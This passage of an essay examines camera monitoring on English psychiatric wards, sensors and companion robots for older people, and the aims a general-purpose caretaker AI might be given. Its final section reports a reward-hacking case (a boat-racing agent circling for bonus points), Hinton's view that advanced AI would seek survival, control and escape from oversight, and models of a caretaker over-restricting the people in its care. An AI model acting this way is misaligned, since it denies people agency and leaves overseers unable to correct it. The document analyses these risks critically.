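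The instruction is hard to follow at three in the morning. Suppose two nurses are looking after 18 patients, and the tablet shows all of them in bed and breathing normally. Opening 18 doors seems only to wake people, which the hospital bought the system to avoid. A nurse who reads the screen and fills in the chart makes a sensible decision each time, and after a few months nobody is going into the rooms. But a nurse at the bedside might notice that a patient has been crying or has hidden something, and can talk to them. Tammy Smith, whose daughter Sophie Alderman died in hospital in Essex in 2022, says in Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) that patients "need someone to ask, 'Are you OK?'"

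Alerts can lose their effect in a similar way. If each of the 18 patients sets off a bathroom alert four times a day, staff get 72 alerts a day, or one every 20 minutes, almost all from someone washing or using the toilet. Staff who rush to every alert will soon stop rushing, and some will turn the sound down. Like bed alarms in nursing homes, these alerts help only if somebody comes.

This seems to have happened in Essex. Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in 2021. Her family's lawyer, Nina Ali, told the Press Association that staff had muted alerts and left Elise alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive. Other witnesses described staff muting alerts or turning down the volume, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026). Smith believes nobody answered an alert about her daughter either. In BBC News' *Trust admits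 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*, Zephan Trent, an executive at the Essex trust, accepted that staff could misuse Oxevision but said training had improved.

North East London's 2021 safety assessment had listed this risk, that a patient might be in danger and the user might not act. The assessors rated it acceptable and found "no high-level risks". They may have imagined one nurse occasionally failing to act, but muting can become routine across a whole ward.

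EconoTimes also reports that five patients whom Oxevision was monitoring at the Essex trust died unexpectedly or by suicide over two years. It rightly adds that this does not show the system caused the deaths. To judge whether it did, we would need to know how many patients Oxevision monitored and how many similar patients died without it. Staff on wards without cameras also skip checks, and some record visits they never made.

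Software could help managers catch this, because it can log when staff open a video or silence an alert, and managers could compare the log with the observation chart. The Lampard Inquiry has published a monthly usage report among the Essex trust's documents, so at least some of this information was available. A hospital that looked only at how often staff used the system could easily mistake heavy use for good care.

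### Does it make wards safer?

The Care Quality Commission asked the research company SQW to review the evidence. SQW examined 68 documents, held 11 interviews and reported in March 2024, but the Commission did not publish the findings until August 2025. Most of the evidence on self-harm came from one study, which found a relative reduction of 44% in bedroom self-harm on wards with cameras, and of 48% in one especially dangerous form of it.

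Those would be large benefits if the cameras caused them. But the figures cover only bedrooms, so some patients may have hurt themselves elsewhere. Patients' accounts in the review also suggested that the technology could increase the risk of self-harm or change its form. A ward that installs a new safety system often gets more training and attention from managers at the same time, and these could reduce self-harm on their own.

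SQW found two studies that reported less use of restrictive practices. In one, a trust recorded 26% less restraint on four intensive care wards. Some people SQW consulted considered the camera itself a restrictive practice. On that view, a hospital could report fewer restrictions only because it had not counted the cameras.

Much of the evidence came from people with a particular view of the technology, as SQW acknowledged. NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental ill-health, cites a wider 2024 review of surveillance on psychiatric wards. It found that the research was generally of low quality and that 28.1% of the studies declared conflicts of interest. A company's involvement in a study is a good reason to want somebody else to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the result false.

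The result of a meta-analysis of Oxevision studies is disputed. According to a critique listed on the website of Stop Oxevision, a campaign run by people who have used these services, the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association between the system and four of five measures of patient safety. The studies may have covered too few wards or incidents to detect a benefit. But the single positive result is weak support too. If the system did nothing and the five measures were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about 23% of the time. Pooling studies also doesn't remove a flaw they share. If hospitals tend to install cameras after a bad few months, incidents will usually fall afterwards with or without the cameras.

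The inquiry heard from two biostatisticians in July 2026, which suggests it did not want to rely on either side's reading of the numbers.

LIO's own count, which Cozens gave to the inquiry, is 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to a patient who could otherwise have come to serious harm. She also said that it had been critical in preventing falls on a dementia ward and had freed staff from paperwork. If one in a hundred of those incidents would otherwise have ended in a death, the system has saved about 18 lives, which would be a strong argument for keeping it. But the count does not show how often a nurse on an ordinary round would have arrived in time, and it has to be weighed against the alerts that nobody answered.

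A better test would have required few resources. Oxford Health installed the system in stages over nine years. If the trust had randomly chosen which wards went first, it could have compared them with the wards still waiting. It could have counted incidents everywhere on each ward and measured how much time staff spent with patients.

### Patients who felt safer and patients who felt watched

Oxford Health's feedback suggests that some patients like the system. NSUN argues that patients who feel reassured often overestimate what it can do. That can be dangerous, because a patient who thinks someone is always watching may not call for help.

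Others find it frightening. Smith said her daughter's illness had made her uncomfortable with cameras and afraid of being spied on, and that the monitoring contributed to her paranoia. There was no clear record that Alderman had understood or agreed to it. A camera in the bedroom also makes Goffman's looping more likely. A patient who insists that something on the wall is watching her may be right, but staff who hear the same complaint from people with delusions could record it as a symptom.

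The number of patients who feel each way is hard to estimate, because the most distressed may not fill in a feedback form, while people who join a campaign are likely to have had worse experiences than most. The British Institute of Human Rights recognises that cameras can help some patients and violate the rights of others. Cozens similarly conceded that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone". Both views support deciding patient by patient rather than switching the cameras on across a ward. In 2023, according to NSUN, the Chief Inspector of Prisons called routine use of the system "intrusive and unnecessary".

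Consent to monitoring is also separate from consent to other uses of the footage. NSUN reports that Stop Oxevision drew the inquiry's attention to research that used video from the cameras and that the Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethics of health research in England, had deemed unethical.

### What the regulators have done

NHS England wrote to mental health providers about these systems in September 2023. East London then reviewed its use of them and concluded that it complied with the trust's own rules on seclusion. In February 2025 NHS England published principles for digital technology on mental health wards, under which hospitals should start from patients' human rights and avoid blanket use. Such principles depend on someone checking whether hospitals follow them.

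Volunteers did much of that checking. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) says that NHS England followed up with trusts and referred ten of them to the Care Quality Commission after the campaigners' own review. The campaigners sent NHS England a mock invoice for 40 months of work, with the hours listed as "inestimable". They also accuse the national bodies of passing responsibility to one another, much as the agencies around Winterbourne View did. Stop Oxevision wants the system removed, so it is not neutral, but SQW's review also found a lack of policy and guidance, and suggested that the Care Quality Commission explain how it would treat these cameras when it inspects a hospital.

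One patient's complaint had a more immediate effect. In March 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS, required the Essex trust to compensate a woman known as Miss B for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her treatment. It also told the trust to change its policy. A 2025 review had already found only "limited assurance" about the trust's consent process. According to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), the trust considered pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. It now leaves the camera off unless a patient gives informed consent, so Miss B's complaint, unlike a successful appeal in Arkansas, changed the rules for other people too.

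Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to investigate whether the system collects, processes and keeps patients' data lawfully. As of October 2026, the regulator had made no finding.

The Lampard Inquiry could make an interim recommendation before its final report. In December 2025 lawyers asked for one that would require the Essex trust to halt bedroom use safely within three months. Lampard answered in the inquiry's *Chair's Response to Submissions Made on 8 December 2025* (2026) that any recommendation needed "a firm evidential basis" and that she would decide after hearing more about the technology. She heard evidence on it in July and then refocused a hearing already planned for October on monitoring and resuscitation, according to the inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026). On 20 October a barrister for more than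 70 bereaved families asked her to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. Another barrister asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and on wards. Lampard had not issued an interim recommendation by 22 October 2026.

Her caution leaves patients under the cameras while she considers the evidence. Suddenly switching the cameras off could also be dangerous on a ward that has come to depend on them, because the ward would first need enough staff to resume the visits. The three months in the December proposal would have allowed some time to arrange that.

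### Trials that changed how staff and patients relate

Other researchers have tried to make wards safer by improving relations between staff and patients. The best-known programme is Safewards, which the nursing researcher Len Bowers and colleagues tested in and around London and reported on in 2015. They randomly assigned 31 wards at 15 hospitals to either Safewards or a programme on staff's physical health, so both groups got something new.

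Safewards consists of ten fairly simple practices. Staff and patients share a few harmless facts about themselves, such as a favourite film. They agree on what each can expect of the other. Staff learn gentler ways to say no and look out for patients who have just had bad news. Patients who are leaving write an encouraging message for the next arrivals.

On shifts with any incidents, the rate of conflict, such as aggression or self-harm, fell by 15% compared with the other wards. The rate of containment, which includes restraint, seclusion, forced medication and close observation, fell by 26%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 34%. The Safewards result comes from a randomised comparison. One trust also reported a 26% fall with cameras, but that figure measures restraint rather than containment as a whole.

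Staff in the trial recorded the incidents themselves and often failed to return the forms, and those who had put effort into Safewards might have reported fewer problems. The trial also lasted only months. A later study in the Australian state of Victoria found that seclusion had fallen by 36% one year after wards adopted the programme, but it did not assign the wards at random.

Putkonen and colleagues (2013) ran a trial with a harder group of patients, men in a secure Finnish hospital who had psychotic illnesses, many with a history of violence. They randomly chose two of four high-security wards for a programme that trained staff and patients to prevent seclusion and restraint. Among other things, staff asked patients in advance what would help them calm down, and went over each incident afterwards to see what they could have done differently.

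| | Programme wards, before | Programme wards, after | Other wards, before | Other wards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-days with seclusion, restraint or room observation | 30% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| Hours of seclusion and restraint per 100 patient-days | 110 | 56 | 133 | 150 |
| Rate of violence | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Time in seclusion and restraint halved on the programme wards, and violence did not rise. This is the most useful finding because staff usually defend these measures as the only way to keep people safe. But each group had only two wards, so one good ward manager could account for much of the difference. The wards also started with very different rates of violence, and all the patients were men in a single hospital.

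Neither trial tested cameras, and both were far too small to show an effect on suicide, which is rare even on psychiatric wards. So they don't show whether removing Oxevision would lead to more deaths or fewer. They do show that staff can use less coercion without a rise in violence, and both programmes depend on staff spending time with patients. A hospital could use the hours that cameras save for this, provided it hasn't already cut those hours from the rota.

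## AI monitoring and companionship for older people

Many older people who live with AI monitoring are in their own homes, and some accept it to avoid moving into an institution. If it works, they may have more freedom than a nursing home would allow, but it can also bring some of a nursing home's alarms and supervision into their homes.

### What is in use in 2026

The simplest devices detect when a door opens or a room gets too cold. Radar units can detect a fall without taking a picture, and strips under a mattress detect when someone turns over or gets up. Newer systems look for changes in a person's habits that might predict problems. *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer* (Congdon, 2026) describes a Canadian company that is testing a sensor that counts toilet flushes. If someone goes to the toilet more often and a mattress pad detects a slightly raised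 temperature, the company sends a nurse within an hour to check for a urinary infection.

Other devices, such as Sensi, monitor people by listening. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises an article by Steven Blum, who uses Sensi to monitor his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. The device records coughs, toilet flushes and snatches of private conversation. The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home* reports that the father found it "pretty weird" but "worth it". The same article also cites a finding by AARP, an American organisation for older people, that a quarter of caregivers already monitor relatives with apps, video, wearable devices or similar technology.

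Companion products range from chatbots on a phone to robots that move around a care home. Xiaoli, a robot sold to Chinese care homes, chats with residents and plays films, and staff can schedule it to find and talk to a particular resident. If it detects a fall, it asks whether the resident needs help and phones for assistance if the resident doesn't answer within ten seconds. Its maker described these functions in *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026), an article in the Chinese economic newspaper 经济参考报.

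### Door sensors in Hefei

Luyang District in Hefei, a city in eastern China, has put devices such as door sensors and smoke detectors in the homes of more than 600 people who live alone, most of them 80 or older. The government-funded scheme began in 2025, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). If a door sensor detects no activity for 24 hours, a community worker gets a phone alert. Family members, community workers and local officials share responsibility for following up.

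The scheme produces about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every 50 days, few enough for someone to take each one seriously. A door sensor also reveals very little about a person's life, and residents can avoid a phone call by opening the door once a day. But someone who falls just after coming home could lie on the floor for a day before anyone gets an alert.

Zhao Fei, the official in charge, said it would be nearly impossible to find such risks through human inspections alone. But the number of alerts doesn't show how many were real emergencies, or whether community workers now make fewer ordinary visits.

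Another centre in Hefei has a more intrusive device, a robot that analyses older people's faces, eyes and small movements and produces a report on their mental state. A resident can't avoid this assessment by opening a door, and may find it hard to dispute.

### Fall alerts at Emory

Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, uses laser distance sensors to warn nurses before a patient gets out of bed. Deepak Gaddipati, who founded the company that makes the sensors, estimates that the system can detect signs 30 to 60 seconds before some patients get up. The device then tells the patient that "help is on the way" and alerts staff.

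Emory first tried the system on one unit, which recorded fewer falls and fall injuries. It then extended the system to five more hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The project could not separate the effect of the sensors from that of the new working routines around them. If managers had chosen the unit because of a recent run of falls, falls would probably have decreased anyway.

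Trials have not shown that ordinary bed alarms prevent falls. Warning nurses earlier could work better, but only if a nurse is close enough to arrive within a minute. Emory Healthcare (2025) presented its technology as a way to give nurses more time for active patient care by having remote colleagues take over tasks such as admissions paperwork. Whether patients get that time depends on how many nurses remain on the ward.

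The number of falls is a useful but incomplete measure of success. If staff persuade a patient back into bed every time they try to get up, the patient won't fall, but may go home too weak to climb the stairs. The hospitals could check for this by also recording how far patients walk and how quickly someone answers each alert.

### Replacing the night round

Some care homes count savings on staff as a success. 经济参考报 reports that Tongle, a home in the Chinese city of Huzhou, saves about 100,000 yuan (roughly US$15,000) a year because sensors have replaced staff patrols. Tongle installed the sensors so that staff could stop doing rounds, whereas English hospitals that put cameras in psychiatric bedrooms told nurses to keep up their visits.

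Radar monitoring may suit many residents. Someone who sleeps well might prefer it to an aide with a torch, and an aide who no longer has to check every room can sit with someone who is awake. But a home can also use the time saved to spend less on staff. At one Beijing home, carers spent nearly 30% of their time on paper records. Electronic records made them 40% more efficient and cut labour costs by 15%, so the home used at least some of the time saved to reduce its wage bill.

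Sensors can also create work. Li Zheming, whose company's platform serves more than 3,000 Chinese care institutions, told the newspaper that many carers resist the equipment and that some devices often give false alarms. The admission is more credible because Li's company sells this technology.

### A man gets up at night

Suppose an 84-year-old man in a care home gets up twice a night to use the toilet. He has early dementia and is unsteady, but he has not fallen. A sensor under his mattress detects that he has sat up, and the software could respond in one of three ways.

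| Response | What happens to him | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | A recorded voice asks him to sit down and wait | The manager or supplier who set up the message | Nobody comes, and he wets himself or learns to stay in bed |
| Call | An aide gets an alert and can walk with him | The manager sets the alert, and the aide decides whether to go and what to do | The aide is busy with someone else |
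| Lock | A door stays shut | Whoever connected the lock to the sensor | He can't reach the toilet, or can't get out in a fire |

When an older man gets up at night, the monitoring system's response depends mostly on settings somebody picked weeks earlier. A person judges the situation that night only if the system calls an aide, who might find that he wants a glass of water or is in pain.

Calling an aide also takes the most staff time. If thirty residents each get up twice a night, the aide gets 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift. At ten minutes per walk, answering them all would take ten hours. A home that has just cut its night staff would be tempted to rely on the recorded voice, and residents would gradually spend more time in bed without anyone deciding that they should.

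None of the systems described above locks a door. Locking the outside door might be justified if this man had walked out in winter in his pyjamas, but locking his bedroom door would be very hard to defend when he only wants to use the toilet.

On a milder setting, the software could alert staff only if he hasn't returned to bed after 15 minutes. He would then walk by himself, perhaps with a light that comes on automatically, and staff would get far fewer alerts. But if he fell, he might lie on the floor for those 15 minutes. Staff could ask him during the day, when he is rested, whether he would accept that risk.

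When an older person lives at home, the alert might go to a relative instead. Donelle and colleagues tested a system in Canada that notified a relative or friend, who could telephone, check a camera if there was one, or send help. Health staff heard about the problem only if that person told them. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach* describes a different system, tried with 48 older people living in poverty. Its alerts could go to the older person as well as to a supporter, a community health worker and a nurse. An older person who gets the alert first has a chance to say that nothing is wrong.

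### What older people and carers want

Three recent studies asked older people or carers for their opinions on these choices. None measured whether anyone became safer, happier or more independent.

Meng and colleagues interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate cognitive impairment, and asked seven doctors and seven relatives about 14 others. One man tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app blocked the change until it could recognise a second person's face. Another objected to having to consult his family about decisions he could make himself, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A man with moderate impairment said such limits would once have made him angry but now suited him. An app could avoid much of this resentment by requiring a relative's approval only for changes that could do serious harm, such as switching off a reminder for heart medication.

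*We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) reports on two workshops held in late 2024 with 18 home aides and six nursing assistants. The participants discussed an imaginary system of home sensors. They watched a video in which a voice assistant advises a man called Mr Jones to sit down because his risk of falling has risen, and alerts his carer, who is doing the laundry. They then suggested changes and sketched their own devices.

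One aide worried that fixed routines make clients feel "like they're prisoners". Yet aides proposed a body camera, a leash and an ankle monitor for clients, and one liked the idea of catching a client with diabetes who had secretly eaten a chocolate bar. They were warier of being monitored themselves. One said that cameras would make aides "slaves to the camera", and several designed off switches. Some welcomed a camera as protection, because clients had hit or racially abused aides and families did not believe the aides. Many also feared losing hours or their jobs.

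These aides resemble the care workers in Wardhaugh and Wilding's account, who had great power over residents but little within their own organisation. This may help explain why the aides wanted control over how they were monitored but suggested more monitoring for clients. Older people did not take part in the workshops, so they could not object to these suggestions themselves.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, interviewed people about a robot that would remind nursing home residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. Only five of the 23 participants were residents; the rest were carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders. Everyone agreed that a resident could refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone,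 but carers worried about accidents, and one said that in this case "safety comes first". That is a fair judgement about a resident who gets lost, but as a general rule it would let staff overrule almost any resident's wish to walk alone.

Residents and carers also disagreed about privacy. One resident expected the robot to keep conversations confidential, while carers wanted to hear about residents' physical and mental condition. Other AI systems could make this conflict worse. Koeszegi (2026) reports on software in Austrian nursing homes that writes care notes from recorded conversations. In a test on 40 real interactions, every summary contained useful information but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. The software could record a joke about escaping as a plan to leave, giving Goffman's looping a new way to begin.

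*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) cites studies in which older people wanted to be able to turn off reminders or the whole system. But an off switch is little use to someone who can't change a setting without another person's face. Consent can also be difficult from the start. Congdon reports that one family was keen on the Canadian system but held back because their mother had dementia and could not agree to it.

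### Do sensors keep people at home?

There is a strong case for trying AI monitoring. *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* cites a survey in which 77% of older Americans wanted to stay in their own homes. It also reports that about half of older people who break a hip in a fall become partly dependent on carers, and another 30% become totally dependent. Many people would willingly give up some privacy to avoid such a fall, or to get help quickly after one.

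Sensors seem to have helped some people stay at home. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, an evaluation based partly on interviews, describes a man whose dementia was rapidly worsening and who refused all home care. His daughter said that sensors let him keep living alone. His realistic alternative may well have been a locked unit.

Randomised trials have not yet shown that this happens often. In *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025) recruited 313 older Canadians who were receiving home care and at risk of needing more. Each had a relative or friend who helped care for them. About a third were randomly chosen to be given sensors, such as motion detectors, door contacts and pressure mats.

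In Ontario, people with sensors had a 30% lower risk of moving to a higher level of care within a year, but the plausible range was from 70% lower to 40% higher. In Nova Scotia, the risk was 10% higher, with an even wider range. The researchers had wanted 480 pairs, and they had to exclude some of those they recruited because of the pandemic. The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit or some harm.

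Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, tested a more sophisticated system in Australia. Software learned each person's routine over 21 days, then flagged unusual changes. Care staff aimed to check the results every working day and get in touch if something looked wrong for two days running. The analysis covered 130 of the 195 people who joined.

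After six months, people with sensors scored 0.045 higher on a measure of care-related quality of life. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 0.08, which they considered clinically significant. By twelve months the gap had shrunk to 0.031 and could easily have been due to chance. The sensors made no clear difference to depression or to how well people managed daily tasks. Staff decided 284 times to contact participants, so the early gain may have come partly from friendly phone calls.

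Monitoring could also hasten a move into a care home. The evaluation of sensors in social care found that activity data sometimes gave people new worries about risk. A daughter who used to hear that her father had slept badly may now see that he was up five times, and conclude that he can't manage at home. She may be right, but he may have been getting up just as often before the sensors were installed.

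### Robots, chatbots and loneliness

Sensors can also help detect loneliness, though this is only useful if somebody then visits or calls the lonely person. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania put seven types of sensor in the homes of 17 older people for six months, according to *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*.

The evidence for companion robots is better than most people might expect, though much of it concerns Paro, a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds but can't hold a conversation. In a small randomised trial in New Zealand, Robinson and colleagues (2013) found that loneliness fell among care home residents who spent time with Paro, compared with residents who did not.

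Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Participants received Paro, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or their usual care. Paro somewhat improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care. But its only clear advantage over the switched-off seal was that people looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the comfort may therefore come from having something soft to hold, which costs far less than a robot.

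Neither trial is much evidence about chatbots, which can talk for hours and remember what someone said. Twelve participants in Meng and colleagues' study had used conversational companions, and most of them had mild impairment or lived alone. One woman sometimes did not want to stop talking, because it felt as if someone was keeping her company. A man said talking to one was "more convenient than talking to other people".

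Some of the programs limit long conversations or tell users to go and do something else. One doctor approved, fearing that chatbots would weaken relationships that were already fragile. The worry is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether users saw their families less. A user with nobody to ring may just spend another hour alone after the chatbot sends them away. A time limit would be easier to justify if someone also visited the user.

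A care home could test this fairly cheaply by giving the chatbot to half the residents who want one and recording visits, outings and loneliness in both groups. It should also plan for the company raising its price or closing the service. In Schulz's experiment, residents who had enjoyed regular visits from students declined after the visits ended, and someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for two years might miss it just as much.

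## General-purpose caretaker AI: what it would be told to aim for

Some people have proposed AI that would look after humanity in general, unlike a fall sensor or a companion chatbot, which looks after one part of a person's life. It would be far more capable than the people in its care. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and the behaviour of today's chatbots. Its behaviour would depend heavily on the aim its builders gave it, and each of the obvious aims has a weakness that could still lead it to control the people it looks after.

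### Williamson's robots

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands ...", small black robots arrive in a town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They take over from the police and the bank tellers, then forbid anything that might hurt anyone. People who resist undergo brain surgery that leaves them content. The robots' inventor, who built them after a war destroyed his planet, tries to stop them. He too has the operation, and afterwards says he is happy.

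The directive includes obedience but not flourishing, and the robots obey only when they consider it safe. Williamson said decades later that the story probably drew on his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. He had felt overprotected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, reportedly considered Williamson's follow-up novel, *The Humanoids*, the best non-technical description of how real AI would probably operate. Williamson meant the novel as a tragedy, but reviewers disagreed about whether it ended happily, because by then the robots had brainwashed the hero into approving of them. Fiction is not evidence about how real machines would behave, and competent builders would presumably write a better directive than the one in the novel, though writing a good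 one is harder than it looks.

### When may a carer say no?

Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, used similar stories to work out what people should want from a machine carer. He concluded that good carers accept people as they are and empower them to look after each other and, where possible, to stop needing care. The Machine in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" does neither. It meets everyone's needs in small separate rooms, and it destroys babies who look likely to grow strong, on the grounds that they would be unhappy there.

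Yet a carer sometimes has to refuse, as when a child tries to push metal into an electrical socket. Christian offers four possible justifications:

- The carer has wishes too, such as not wanting the child to die.
- The child's future self would be grateful.
- The refusal serves the person's higher goals over a passing impulse.
- Some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

He does not choose between them. An appeal to the future self is probably the easiest to abuse, because nobody can consult that person yet and the carer helps shape who they become.

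*Care Norms and Carebots* (Respess, 2026) raises a more basic objection to machine care. It argues that empathy involves a felt recognition that both people are vulnerable, which robots lack. That may be a good reason not to call what robots do care. But we can't infer from it whether a machine would drift toward control, since human carers can feel empathy and still do so. The carers in the Dorset nursing home, for example, were fond of the residents they had stopped treating as answerable for their own acts.

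### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work underlying modern AI, thinks people will not be able to keep much cleverer machines submissive. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that such systems would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his view of the alternative: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton admitted he did not know how to give AI such instincts.

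Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", according to TechCentral.ie (2026). He seems to think this is realistic, since he expects a superintelligent assistant to get around any attempt to control it. But custodial care is dangerous because nobody can dismiss the carer. A baby's control over its mother is limited, too. It can get fed by crying, but she decides where it sleeps and whether it goes out.

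Most babies eventually grow up and leave, but people might always be less capable than Hinton's AI mothers. The phrase "maternal instincts" could mean wanting a child to become independent or wanting only to keep it safe. Only the first gives a mother a reason to let her child climb trees.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton's framing was wrong and that nobody should have to give up their dignity; she wants AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, prefers to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on a body chemistry that computers don't have (TechCentral.ie). Li was still describing AI as a tool in August 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). She is right about what people stand to lose, but calling AI a tool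 doesn't answer Hinton's worry about systems that people can no longer control.

In October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests a version of the idea in a tiny simulated world. A "mother" network trains a "child" network, which can bring water to thirsty people, replace poisoned water or earn rewards from a task of its own. The child learns how acceptable each action is for the people affected. A veto rules out unacceptable actions whenever an acceptable one exists, however large the reward. Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes after the mother was gone.

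Balogh's guarantee covers only worlds whose rules the designer has set out in advance. The only harms it counts are poisoning someone and leaving a request unanswered for too long, so the child could bring water to a man who would rather fetch his own and do nothing wrong by this standard. Balogh also proves that if a network's objective and inputs leave out what happens to other people, relabelling the harms makes no difference to what it learns. By the same logic, a caretaker would have no reason to protect flourishing unless flourishing were part of its objective.

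### A caretaker that undercounts flourishing

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what can happen when the objective includes flourishing but gives it too little weight. A caretaker chooses a level of restriction, x, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). The loss from harm is 10(1 − x)², which falls as restriction increases, and the loss of flourishing is 10x², which rises. The total loss is lowest at x = 0.5, where each loss is 2.5 and the total is 5.

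If the caretaker counts only a share, w, of the lost flourishing, it minimises 10(1 − x)² + 10wx². Setting the slope to zero gives 1 − x = wx, so the caretaker chooses x = 1/(1 + w).

| Share of lost flourishing counted (w) | Restriction chosen (x) | Cost the caretaker counts | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 10.0 |

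With w = 0.1, moving from the best level of restriction to the chosen level cuts the counted cost from 2.75 to 0.91 but raises the true cost from 5 to 8.3. A manager who saw only the caretaker's figures would think it was doing very well. In practice w is likely to be below 1, because a fall is much easier to record than a dull afternoon.

A caretaker can restrict someone heavily without undercounting lost flourishing. For someone in greater danger, whose cost of harm is 30(1 − x)², the best level of restriction is 0.75. In this model, undercounting harm is just as bad as undercounting lost flourishing. A caretaker that counts all the lost flourishing but only a tenth of the harm chooses x = 0.09, and the true cost is again 8.3.

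### Obeying instructions

The simplest aim for a caretaker is to do as it is told. If the instructions come from the resident, the resident in effect chooses x, and it doesn't matter how the caretaker would have weighed the drawbacks.

But instructions seldom say everything a person means. Christian describes an AI system that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, trained in 2016 to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it kept circling a harbour to collect bonus items. Similarly, if a daughter tells a caretaker to stop her father falling, the surest way to do that is to keep him in his chair.

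Her instruction also raises the question of whom the caretaker should obey. Her father might tell it to let him walk, while the manager of his care home might tell it to save staff time. Always obeying the resident can be dangerous, because a confused man may ask it to open the door to a main road at night.

### Learning what people want

A machine can also learn what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers which goal would explain a person's behaviour and adopts that goal as its own. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed this into what researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the machine get the same score, based on how well things turn out for the person, but only the person knows what counts as a good outcome. The machine starts out uncertain about this, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept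 correction.

Suppose a caretaker is deciding whether to lock a man's door at night. It estimates a 60% chance that this would suit him, which is worth 4 points, and a 40% chance that he would hate it, which loses 5 points. Locking the door without asking is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 points on average. If he always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points on average, because the caretaker locks the door only when he would want it to.

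But custodial carers often doubt the resident's judgement. If the man answers correctly with probability q, asking him and doing as he says is worth 2.4q − 2(1 − q) points. q must be above about 55% for this to beat locking the door without asking. A caretaker that thinks he is right half the time will therefore lock the door whatever he says. This is reasonable if the estimate is accurate. If it is too low, he will struggle to correct it, because the caretaker already discounts what he says. Goffman's patients faced the same problem when staff treated their complaints as symptoms.

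Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what people want. Christian points out that a machine learning from a compulsive gambler's behaviour would help them gamble. Most chatbot developers have instead trained their systems partly on ratings from many people, which teaches the systems what a typical rater approves of. That may work badly for someone with unusual wishes.

### Keeping options open

A caretaker could try to leave people as many options as possible instead of guessing what they want. Researchers call this empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future states of its environment, or roughly how much a person's choices affect what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has one predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes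 a person can bring about. Someone who can reach eight places has 3 bits of empowerment, which falls to 1 bit if a locked door leaves only two.

This aim has two advantages for residents. Locking a resident in lowers the score even if they have stopped complaining, and the caretaker doesn't have to decide whether the resident's judgement is sound.

A count of options is a poor measure of their value, though. Eight television channels could score as highly as eight places to visit. Some of the best things people do, such as having a child or promising to stay with someone, also close off options.

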